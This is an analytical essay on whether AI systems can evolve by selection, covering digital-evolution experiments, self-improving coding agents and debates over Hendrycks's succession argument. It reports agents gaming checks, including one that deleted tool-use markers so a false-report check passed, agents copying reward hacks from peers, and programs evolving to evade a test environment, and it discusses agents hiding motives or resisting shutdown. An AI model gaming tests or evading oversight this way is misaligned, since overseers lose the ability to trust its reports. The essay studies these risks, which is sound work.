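Before Darwin, Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought that animals pass on improvements they acquire during their lives. Most animals can't do this genetically, but an AI system's developers can save what it has learned and give it to the next version. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, November 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out how much difference this kind of inheritance makes.

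Each individual in their model chooses one of two actions. In any generation only one action succeeds, and individuals that chose the other leave no offspring. A line of descent that always chose the same action would eventually die out, so the line that grows fastest is one whose members divide between the actions in proportion to how often each succeeds. If the first action succeeds with probability p and a fraction f of the line chooses it, the growth the line loses in each generation is

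R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

R is zero when f equals p. Lo and Zhao suppose that p suddenly rises from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour, and the rest have the old one, whose R is now about 0.081. They then count the generations until the whole population's loss falls to 1 per cent of its starting value.

- **Darwinian evolution** takes about 145 generations. Behaviour is fixed at birth, so the rare type has to spread through selection. Its odds grow by about 8 per cent a generation on average, and it needs roughly 114 generations just to reach half the population.
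- **Lamarckian evolution** takes about 22 generations. The maladapted individuals learn, and their line closes a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation. The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so the gap has to shrink to a tenth of its original size, and 0.9 to the power of 22 is just under 0.1.
- **Agent-directed evolution** takes about 6 generations. Before learning, the line also tries out a new variant that closes up to half of the gap. If it tries ten variants and keeps the best, the time falls to about 4 generations.

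The exact figures depend on the model's settings. With these settings, inherited learning beats selection in the long run only if it closes more than about 8 per cent of the gap in each generation. The model also assumes that learning moves in the right direction and uses no measurements from real AI systems.

All three populations start with variants that differ in fitness and pass their behaviour on. But once learning is inherited, the two lines become more alike, so the better one loses its advantage and selection has smaller differences in fitness to act on. The maladapted line improves instead of being replaced. A population can therefore meet Lewontin's conditions and adapt quickly with selection causing little of the adaptation.

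Lo and Zhao also consider what happens if the test that guides learning rewards the wrong behaviour. The agents then converge on that behaviour, and they converge faster if they try more variants. In the model, selection eventually corrects the mistake because a line with the right behaviour still exists and outgrows the other, but this can take a very long time if the two behaviours are similar.

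### Drexler's objection

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *The Resource Frame* (2026) that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, network designs, training procedures and data. Developers keep whatever performs well on the tasks they care about. He thinks that comparing AI systems with organisms therefore misidentifies what is being selected. An organism has to stay alive to reproduce, so every animal descends from ancestors that did. An AI system in training faces no comparable test, because training does not measure its survival.

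Drexler adds that training differs from a struggle between rivals. An animal that dies young contributes nothing to later generations. In gradient descent, the usual method of training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights of one network to reduce its errors, and even a bad intermediate version informs the next adjustment. He also doubts that many AI systems are individuals. One application may call on dozens of models for a few seconds each, and many separate copies may receive the same update based on what all of them encountered.

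This is a good objection to treating training as a contest for survival among AI systems. It is weaker against selection after training, when people decide which finished models to deploy, fine-tune or abandon. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists both training and the choices of people who deploy and use agents as sources of selection pressure. Drexler accepts that such pressures exist but argues that they favour usefulness to humans, which is a claim about step 3. He also allows that models can learn to imitate the survival instincts of the people whose writing they train on. His objection does not refute step 2, but anyone who relies on that step must name something other than a network in the middle of training.

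### A checklist for one coding agent

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose a practical test for evolvable AI, meaning AI systems whose parts or variants are copied with heritable differences and selected. They want regulators to ask of any system, "Can this system become a lineage?" The table applies their five-property checklist to an ordinary coding agent, a language model that can run commands on a programmer's computer, start helper agents and save notes for its next session.

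| Property | How the coding agent shows it | What has the property |
|---|---|---|
| It creates new instances | It starts helpers for parts of a task | The running agent |
| Changes persist and are passed on | Each session reads the notes from earlier ones | The notes |
| It produces variation | The agent and the programmer rewrite the notes | The notes |
| It is under selection | Customers choose between this product and its rivals | The product |
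| It can act on its environment | It runs commands and opens web pages | The running agent |

The third column shows that no single thing has all five properties. There is therefore no lineage, and the coding agent cannot evolve by selection. The running agent makes copies of itself as helpers, but they disappear when the task is finished. The notes change and persist, but they stay in one project and nobody copies them. Customers select among products, but the company does not build its next product from one programmer's notes. An assessor who looked only at the first two columns would tick all five boxes and wrongly conclude that the agent can evolve.

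Suppose one helper keeps running after its task is done. It survives longer than the others, but the habit does not spread, because the next helper starts from the company's original file, not from the helper that kept running.

Arguments about succession can switch units in the same way. Someone might argue that AI models vary and inherit traits, that firms which use AI outcompete firms which don't, and that agents which resist being switched off will therefore take over. The first premise is about models, the second is about firms, and the conclusion is about running agents, so the conclusion could be false even if both premises are true. To repair the argument, one would have to show that agents which resist being switched off leave more copies, and that those copies inherit the resistance.

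A fairly small change could turn the coding agent's notes into a lineage. Suppose the agent copied its notes into each new project, edited them as it worked, and kept copying the versions that helped it pass the most tests. The notes would then have variation, inheritance and differences in fitness. If one version made 1.2 copies a week for every copy the others made, the spread formula predicts that it would go from 1 to 99 per cent of projects in about 50 weeks. The model's weights would not have changed, so a safety test of the model alone could miss the change in the notes.

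Rana and Singh's proposals would help detect a case like this. They want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent for prompts, memories, tools, merged models and deployment settings. They also propose fixed limits, including a ban on agents that acquire cloud computing on their own or deploy themselves without supervision. They cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, helpers, skills and memory during one unbroken run, as an example of why this is becoming urgent. An agent that revises itself is still one individual, but it would start a population if it or its developers made several copies and let each one pass on its own revisions.

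## Using evidence from evolution run on computers

In 1953 the mathematician Nils Barricelli filled a row of 512 memory cells on an early computer in Princeton with numbers that copied themselves along the row by simple rules. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) repeated some of his experiments and describe what he found in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*. Some numbers formed groups that could reproduce only together. Other groups were parasites that could copy themselves only in the presence of a host, and they sometimes killed it.

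Experiments like Barricelli's are the closest thing to direct evidence about how selection affects software. Each experiment's implications for AI depend on what reproduced in it, where the variation came from and who decided which variants spread.

### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra around 1990. In it, short programs reproduce in a computer's memory. Ray gave them no task. They competed for processor time and memory, as *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts, and the programs that copied themselves fastest tended to spread.

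Ray wrote the first program, the "ancestor", by hand in 80 instructions. It located its own beginning and end, reserved a block of memory the same size, copied itself into the block and released the copy as a separate program with its own share of processor time. It repeated this in an endless loop. Ray (1995) explains that 48 of the 80 instructions did nothing when they ran. In groups of four, they served as labels that the program searched for to find its own parts, such as the copying procedure. Variation came from random errors. When memory filled up, the system deleted programs, mostly the oldest.

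Copying fewer instructions takes less time, so selection favoured short programs. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. If there was room, its numbers could double nearly six times, growing about 60-fold, while the ancestor's doubled once.

Parasites became short by losing the copying procedure. A typical one had about 45 instructions. It searched nearby memory for the label on a host's copying procedure and ran that instead, which Tierra's rules allowed. The parasite had to copy little more than half as much code as its host, but it could not reproduce without a host nearby, so it lost its advantage when hosts became scarce. Hosts immune to parasites then evolved, followed by hyper-parasites, which took processor time from the parasites that tried to use them. Ray told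 Messenger that he had not expected any of this.

Tierra therefore shows that selection alone can produce exploitation, even among programs far too simple to intend anything. It is weaker evidence about how easily this happens elsewhere, because Ray designed Tierra's programming language so that a program would often still work after a random change, and most programming languages are not like that.

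### Avida

Avida is a later system in which programs copy themselves and experimenters can reward chosen tasks with extra processor time. Richard Lenski and colleagues (2003) used it in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* to study how selection builds a function that needs many instructions working together. Each population held up to 3,600 programs, all descended from a hand-written one that could only copy itself. Variation came from random copying errors. The researchers chose to reward nine logical operations on binary numbers and gave more processor time for the harder ones. The hardest, called "equals", compares two numbers digit by digit and marks where they agree.

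Programs that could compute "equals" evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, the researchers rewarded "equals" but none of the simpler operations, and it never evolved. If each of those populations had still had a 46 per cent chance of evolving "equals", the probability of 50 failures would have been less than one in a trillion.

No particular simpler operation was essential for evolving "equals", as long as some simpler operations earned a reward. The first programs to compute "equals" differed from their parents by only one or two mutations but relied on many earlier ones, a few of which were harmful when they first appeared.

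The result bears on arguments that selection will give AI systems an elaborate trait, such as the ability to conceal a plan for months. If variation is random, anyone making such an argument has to identify simpler traits that selection would favor along the way. This requirement is weaker where a designer, or an agent that can edit code, can put many parts together at once.

### Self-copying programs from random code

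Tierra and Avida started with a program that could already copy itself, but Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started with random bytes. Their "soup" held 131,072 strings of 64 bytes, which were run as programs in a language with ten instructions. Most bytes were not instructions and did nothing.

In each round, or epoch, the computer paired the strings at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as a single program and then separated the halves. A program in this language can write over its own text, so either half could change. The researchers set no task and did not score the programs.

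In about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs arose and took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. Turning off random mutation made little difference. Only 3 of 1,000 short runs, lasting 128 epochs, ended in a takeover, so very few of the soups can have contained a successful replicator from the start. When the researchers added a working replicator they had written, it took over within 128 epochs in only 22 per cent of runs. Another program could overwrite it before it had made enough copies, which is an example of drift.

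Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. A follow-up with two of the same authors, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), contradicts this. It used a detector that can recognise a replicator before it spreads. The soup produced its first replicator after about 5 million programs on average. Drawing strings completely at random took 29 million, but drawing them at random from a better mixture of bytes took only 94,000. Random drawing was enough to find a replicator, but the replicator could take over only if programs interacted.

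The length of the shortest possible replicator also seems to affect whether replicators appear. In a version of the language Forth, where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. No replicators appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, for which the shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. None appeared in a variant of SUBLEQ that allowed a 25-byte replicator either. Yet when the researchers put a hand-written replicator into either SUBLEQ soup, it often took over.

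A language model's weights take up billions of bytes and need other software to run. These experiments give no reason to expect that a model would start copying itself through accidents in its code. If one did copy itself, the behaviour would have to come from its training, instructions or designers.

### Computer viruses

Outside the laboratory, programs have been copying themselves since the early 1970s. Bob Thomas wrote Creeper in 1971 to move between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that copied itself. David Moore and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, found that Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, with every copy carrying the same 376 bytes.

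Computer viruses differ in how well they spread, and antivirus software selects among them by removing those it recognises. But new variants have come almost entirely from human authors, which is why Boudry and Friederich call viruses a marginal case. A polymorphic virus does change as it spreads, encrypting each copy with a new key so that antivirus software will not recognise it. But the decrypted code does the same thing as before, so selection has no new behaviour to build on.

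Computer viruses have copied themselves in the open for fifty years without evolving, partly because a random change to ordinary machine code usually does nothing useful or crashes the program. Tierra's language tolerated such changes. A virus that could call on a language model might rewrite itself in ways that worked, and would then have the heritable variation that earlier viruses lacked. The history of those viruses is therefore little reassurance about programs that can write code.

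### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. What reproduces in their system is a coding agent, meaning the program that gives a language model its tools and working procedure. The language model itself never changes. The system begins with one simple agent and repeats these steps:

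1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its test score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test attempts and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200. (These are the numbers for SWE-bench, one of the two benchmarks.)
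5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. When a newer language model replaced the original, the first agent scored 19 per cent and the evolved one 59.5 per cent, so the improvements were not specific to one model.

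Zhang and colleagues also tested the system without its archive, so that each new agent descended from the latest working version. In a separate test, the original agent made all the edits. Both versions did worse than the full system. The winning agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents, much as some harmful mutations in Avida led to later gains.

The population meets Lewontin's conditions, but people controlled the selection. They chose the benchmarks and wrote the rule for picking parents, which the agents could not change. The rule also weakened selection by making successful parents less likely to be picked again. Later systems have loosened some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026)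 covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descent is, a measure closer to biological fitness than a single test score.

In another run, Zhang and colleagues rewarded agents for fixing a problem in which the language model sometimes wrote that it had used a tool, and even made up the tool's output, when it had not used one. To detect these false reports, the researchers had the agent's code record special markers whenever it used a tool, then checked whether the model's own text imitated them. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by reducing the false reports. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications because it had removed the markers, against instructions, so the check no longer found anything even though the false reports continued. The researchers had hidden the check's code from the agents, and found that this kind of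 cheating was more common when they did not.

### Learning from rewards after training

The language model in the Darwin Gödel Machine stayed the same while the code around it evolved. An agent's behaviour can also change without any change to its weights or code, because it reacts to its prompt. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether experience in the prompt can undo what training has taught.

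In their first experiment, agents solved maths problems either by reasoning alone, which deducted 0.2 points, or by writing and running code, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer to an easy problem earned 1.2 points, for a net gain of 1 point without code or 0.5 with it. The researchers trained two versions of a small language model to use code, then gave each version up to five easy problems before a hard one, keeping a record of its earlier choices and rewards in the prompt.

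One trained version used code on 57 per cent of hard problems when it was given no easy problems first, but on 17 per cent after five easy ones. Its accuracy fell from 59 to 45 per cent. The accuracy of the model without the extra training fell less, from 55 to 50 per cent, which left it more accurate than the trained version.

A second experiment put eight agents together for three rounds and asked each one whether to "collude". When success required four colluders, the untrained model colluded 77 per cent of the time at first. The more effective of two training methods cut this to 36 per cent, but the rate then climbed again. The rate also climbed when success required only two colluders, but when it required six or eight, early failures drove the rate down, often almost to zero.

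"Collusion" is a misleading word for what these agents did, because nobody outside the group lost anything. Their prompts described investing in a shared pool, which raised everyone's money by 20 per cent if enough agents invested and cost the investors 20 per cent if too few did. Experience overrode a trained preference in this experiment, but the agents might equally have been learning to cooperate. Experience does not always override training. In a third experiment, on bargaining, a model trained to keep to its assigned side rarely departed from it in six rounds.

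These agents learned from rewards and, in the group experiments, also from watching one another. None of them reproduced, so natural selection did not change their behaviour.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest study of behaviour spreading between AI agents, with 17 experiments on 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The agents had instructions not to write code to get round a test and to report any problem they could not solve as specified.

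Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. Working alone, it cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams that could read one another's earlier submissions, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work. Models differed greatly, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

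Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. An agent may treat the label as permission, or it may learn a method that works. Both seem to contribute. When the record also noted that auditors had later overturned the label, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent, which fits the first explanation. But when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents who saw the rejected work still cheated, which fits the second.

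Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from a single agent. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent always cheated. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats grew from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Where planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 per cent. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so these rates do not estimate how much agents cheat in ordinary use.

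### Selection or social learning?

The odds of cheating in the silent networks rose about 3.5-fold in three rounds, but not through selection. Every position in the network held exactly one agent in each round, so no agent left more successors than another. In the Price equation, fitness, w, is therefore 1 for every agent and the covariance term is zero. The whole increase is transmission change, in this case social learning. Applying the spread formula to it would give a selection coefficient of about 0.5 per round, which would be meaningless.

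We could not have learned this from the curve alone. Imagine 1,000 agents that never see one another's work, of which 10 per cent cheat. After each round, the operator starts two copies of every agent that cheated successfully and one of every honest agent, and the copies inherit their parent's habits. Cheating rises to 18 per cent after one round and 31 per cent after two. This is natural selection with a selection coefficient of s = 1, and its curve would look much like the one for the networks.

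An experiment could separate the two processes by varying what agents can see and which agents get copied:

| | Agents cannot see others' work | Agents can see others' work |
|---|---|---|
| **Each agent has one successor** | Neither process can spread cheating | A rise must come from social learning |
| **Accepted agents get more copies** | A rise from copying alone is selection | Both processes can contribute |

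Vaid's networks belong in the top right cell. For selection to work in the bottom row, cheating would also have to be heritable, and the evidence for that is mixed. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even when that problem's record was empty. The rate was 70 per cent, against 32 per cent for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Cheating depended mostly on what the agent could see at the time, and little of the habit passed to a successor.

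We could instead count the cheat itself as the individual, as with the training method that ten laboratories adopted. But in the experiment where Vaid checked, every agent that cheated had written its own code. The agents passed on at most an idea, which each worked out for itself, and the idea's spread didn't displace any agents.

Social learning can be as harmful as selection, and faster, because it doesn't require anyone to make copies. The two need different remedies, since hiding or correcting the shared record would slow learning but not affect selection. If developers trained later models on accepted work that included cheats, the cheating might become heritable, which Vaid names as an open question.

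### What carries over to advanced AI

The best-supported lesson is that whatever is scored, some variant will exploit the score. The agent that deleted the markers did this by editing its own code, and the agents in the cheating study did it by reasoning about a faulty test. Random mutation can also produce such exploits. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues (2020) report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, tried to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that had sped up. The programs evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying themselves there. When Ofria made the two environments look alike, programs evolved that only sometimes did the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test. A developer who deletes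 AI systems that fail a safety test should expect the same pressure towards evading the test, whether the variation comes from chance or from design.

The evidence on parasitism applies to AI systems only where one system can make use of another. The blog post *Evolving AI* (2026) quotes a research paper's claim that selfish replication "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation", even in very simple systems. Barricelli's numbers and Ray's programs support the part about parasitism, but both worlds allowed one replicator to make use of another. Avida by default gives each program its own protected memory, which prevents the kind of parasitism that evolved in Tierra. AI agents that share accounts, tools or computing budgets are more like Tierra's programs, though their operators can change that. The evidence for deception is weaker. Ofria's programs behaved differently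 when tested, but they did so without having or needing any beliefs about him.

The speeds seen in these experiments do not carry over to other systems. In the random soup, a replicator typically reaches half the strings in a number of steps close to the logarithm of the soup's size. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues let strings interact only with near neighbours on a grid, the time grew with the length of the grid's sides. For 32,400 strings, the base-2 logarithm is about 15, while the side of a square grid is 180. The same language therefore gives very different speeds depending on which strings can interact. Ray's choice of error rate and the two weeks that the Darwin Gödel Machine needed are also specific to their own experiments.

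These worlds are also tiny. Jain, Reimers and Nichele (2026), in *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*, studied neural networks that spread across a grid by copying themselves with random changes. Each network had 44 parameters, so a full grid of 40,000 networks had about 1.8 million, less than a thousandth of the number in the small language model that Han and colleagues used for maths problems. Evolution in a small world also might not keep producing novelty if it ran for longer. Ashford and colleagues note that when the same rules applied everywhere, Barricelli's worlds produced new organisms but not open-ended evolution.

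Finally, replacement in these experiments results partly from their design. Tierra has a fixed amount of memory, an Avida population has a maximum size, and the random soup always holds the same number of strings. Once the limit is reached, one kind of program can increase only if another decreases. Because the experimenters set that limit, the takeovers they observed are not evidence about whether AI systems and humans compete for a fixed total of anything.

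## Finding out who does the selecting and which traits that favours

Step 3 of the succession argument is that selection among AI systems favours traits that work against humans, such as deception or the pursuit of power. Writers who accept that AI can evolve disagree about this step mainly because they disagree about who, if anyone, is choosing. The answer varies by system, since nobody chose which programs spread in Tierra, but the builders of the Darwin Gödel Machine chose both the tests and the rule for picking parents.

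### Competition and weaker constraints

Hendrycks imagines companies that adapt AI agents to their own needs. Each agent has a goal, such as planning a marketing campaign, and constraints, such as "don't lie". A careful company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The less constrained agent can do everything the other can, and can also break the law when that would help it reach its goal. Hendrycks expects it to perform better in general, forcing rival companies to adopt similar agents or lose business.

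The same pressure applies to supervision. Checking an agent's decisions takes time, so a company is tempted to stop after months without a serious mistake. States at war may have even less choice. In one of Hendrycks's examples, commanders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons but are certain to lose the war if only the enemy uses them. Both sides may then take the risk, although neither wants the likely result.

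As evidence that this is already happening, Hendrycks points to the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. The deep-learning systems that displaced such programs perform far better, but their own developers understand them less. Developers did give up a safety property to compete, but the opacity came with the better performance and did not itself help a program to win. The history is therefore evidence that competition can spread a harmful trait along with a useful one, which is a weaker claim than that harmful traits are an advantage.

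Hendrycks calls the resulting agents selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information, often at the expense of others, whatever they intend. Male lions that kill cubs fathered by rivals are selfish in this sense, because the mothers become ready to mate sooner and the killers leave more offspring. An AI system that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless can also be selfish, even if it has no concept of a person. Like a worker bee that dies defending its hive, an AI that sacrifices itself for others like it can be selfish too, because the survivors carry the same information.

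A definition this wide makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming, because any AI product that sells well spreads its information, even a harmless one. Step 3 needs the narrower claim that AI systems spread by doing something that harms people. To judge the claim that natural selection favours selfish AI, a reader therefore needs to know which trait the writer means and who is harmed by it.

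### Why kinship, reciprocity and group selection may not protect humans

Evolution has also produced much cooperation. Vampire bats feed neighbours that have found no blood that night, and some bacteria die to supply nitrogen to the rest of their chain. Hendrycks concludes that the mechanisms behind such behaviour would mostly lead AI systems to be good to one another rather than to humans.

One mechanism is kin selection. A gene for helping relatives can spread because the relatives often carry the same gene. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when this happens. Helping spreads if

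rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up and b is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains. The relatedness, r, measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's gene. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

Suppose an animal loses one offspring on average by giving an alarm call, and the call saves three for the animal next to it. If the neighbour is a full sibling, rb is 1.5, which is more than the one offspring lost, so the habit of calling spreads. If the neighbour is a cousin, rb is only 0.375, and the habit dies out. A cousin would have to gain more than eight offspring for the habit to spread.

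A person does not carry copies of whatever an AI system passes on, so r between them is zero. No benefit to the person, however large, can then make up for a cost to the AI. Between two identical copies of an agent in a mixed population, r is close to 1, and selection would favour an agent that gave up resources whenever its copy gained more than it lost. Kin selection among AI systems would therefore produce favouritism towards their own kind, as Hendrycks says. (His text states the inequality the wrong way round, since the ratio of cost to benefit has to be below the relatedness, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.)

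Reciprocity can make unrelated individuals cooperate if each can expect something back. If a helper gives up 1 unit of benefit for a 10 per cent chance of a returned favour worth 5, the expected return is 0.5 and the helper loses. Hendrycks thinks AI systems will have too little to gain from helping humans once they can do everything better than people can. He compares this to how rarely we cooperate with ravens, which have little to offer us. Reputation among humans fails to encourage cooperation for the same reason, since it is useful only while humans can reward it.

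Group selection works when groups of cooperators outcompete other groups. If a team of humans and AI systems produces 100 units and the AI systems alone would produce 110, selection between groups will favour all-AI teams. It will favour mixed teams for as long as people add more to a team's output than they take away.

This reasoning has a gap, because the cost c in Hamilton's rule is a net cost, which includes anything the recipient does in return. Suppose that answering users carefully takes computing time that could have run one more copy of an assistant, but satisfied users cause three more copies to run. The net cost is then minus 2, and careful answering spreads even though r is zero. An AI system can therefore evolve to serve people without being related to them, if people decide how many copies of it there are. Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity can work for a while, so much depends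 on how long people keep making that decision.

### Cowen's demand for a model

Soon after Hendrycks published his paper in 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that it contained no formal model. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he wrote that evolutionary biology and economics have many models of competition, and asked why Hendrycks had reached such an extreme conclusion without building one.

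Cowen wanted any model to include consumer choice and contracts. People will use and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least early on, and few people want a ruthless assistant. People can also use what economists call principal-agent contracts, in which someone who cannot watch a worker's every move ties the worker's reward to results. If AI systems respond to such rewards and are indifferent to risk, Cowen suggested, people might get everything they want from them. If the systems dislike risk, they will do too little work but still some, and people will stop investing in any that do none.

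Contracts of this kind depend on the agent caring about the reward and the principal being able to tell a good result from one that only looks good. Neither is certain with AI. But Cowen was right that a model would help, as even a very small one shows.

Suppose an agent that always obeys the law earns its company 100 a month. A less constrained agent earns 110, but with probability q the authorities catch it and fine the company F. Its expected earnings are 110 − qF. With a fine of 100, the figures are:

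- If the authorities catch it in 5 per cent of months, it earns 105 and has an advantage.
- If they catch it in 10 per cent of months, it earns 100 and has no advantage.
- If they catch it in 20 per cent of months, it earns 90 and loses out.

If companies copy agents in proportion to earnings, the selection coefficient in the first case is 0.05. By the spread formula, the lawbreaking agent would then take about 188 months, or nearly 16 years, to go from 1 to 99 per cent of the market. At a 20 per cent detection rate, it would disappear instead. These numbers are illustrative, but Hendrycks's claim about weaker constraints depends on law enforcement as much as on evolution.

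Enforcement also affects which lawbreakers survive. If one lax agent is clumsy and gets caught in 20 per cent of months, while another hides its violations and gets caught in 5 per cent, the authorities drive out the first and leave the second with an advantage. Raising the fine to 250 would cut the second agent's expected earnings to 97.5, so it would lose out too, but an agent caught in fewer than 4 per cent of months would still come out ahead.

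### Dogs, aircraft and control over breeding

Biologists usually call an animal population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it later escapes that control. By this test house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich apply the same test to AI and conclude that it is domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop, release and discard. GPT-5, for example, did not evolve from GPT-4 through competition in the wild.

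Which traits spread depends on who does the selecting. For many dog breeds, people have killed aggressive animals or stopped them from breeding, so meekness and obedience spread. Variation, heredity and differences in fitness were all present, and competition to reproduce could be as severe as in any wild population, but docile dogs won because breeders wanted them. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks changes definitions partway through his argument. They say he uses the minimal definition of natural selection, which covers breeding, to show that it applies to AI, then predicts selfishness, which is typical only of selection that nobody guides.

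They make a similar point about markets. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they do not trust and partly because governments regulate safety. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its safety standards.

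The comparison with airlines holds best where the buyer suffers the harm and can see it. A plane crash kills customers and makes the news. An AI agent that deceives a regulator for its owner's benefit harms other people, perhaps without anyone noticing, and the owner has no commercial reason to reject such an agent. Safety then depends on the law holding someone responsible. Boudry and Friederich include regulation and liability among the pressures they rely on, but they concede that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor because it has so many uses and its workings are hard to understand. They also warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe", since people breed fighting dogs and may breed AI weapons.

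Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection. He argues that if a company picks whichever agent will keep it in business, competition in effect determines the choice. A developer that breeds out selfish traits may lose to one that does not, and by the time a trait causes trouble, people may depend on the system too much to replace it. He also doubts that breeders can remove traits they cannot see. Human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, partly because aggressive people behave well when others are watching.

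An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfish motives in the same way. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would already need to have such motives, so the deception cannot explain where they came from. For natural selection to produce them, AI systems would have to become slightly more selfish with each generation, for many generations, without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good answer to the claim that selection would create hidden motives. It is less reassuring about the danger itself, because such motives could arise in other ways, such as through training on human writing, and selection could then preserve them.

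### Breeding for intelligence

In April 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI*, a warning by two evolutionary biologists, Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, and an AI researcher, Luc Steels. The paper distinguishes two ways in which AI could evolve. In breeder scenarios, humans set the selection criteria and control copying. In ecosystem scenarios, AI systems copy themselves in open environments, and whatever persists spreads. These correspond to what Boudry and Friederich call domestication and going feral.

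The paper's main objection to the comparison with dogs is that AI developers select for intelligence. Farmers have bred cows for milk and maize for larger cobs, and neither trait helps the organism escape. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* says that selecting for intelligence "may erode control and weaken the alignment", because people have controlled other species largely by being cleverer than them.

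Breeders call it a correlated response when selecting for one trait changes another that tends to go with it. Suppose a developer keeps the higher-scoring half of its candidate models in each generation, which raises the average test score by 10 points. If each extra point comes with a 0.2 percentage point increase in the rate of unauthorised actions, that rate rises by 2 percentage points per generation, though nobody wanted it to. If the two traits are unconnected, selecting for test scores doesn't change that rate. The developer can cancel the effect by selecting against unauthorised actions, if it can measure them.

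So the objection depends on whether intelligence and resistance to control go together in AI systems. Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that they need not. Programmers have improved chess programs for decades, and the programs now easily beat every human player but are no harder to control. This shows that skill at a task does not by itself produce a wish to dominate. But chess programs can only choose moves, so they provide little evidence about agents with access to email, money and other computers, which have many more ways to use their intelligence against their operators.

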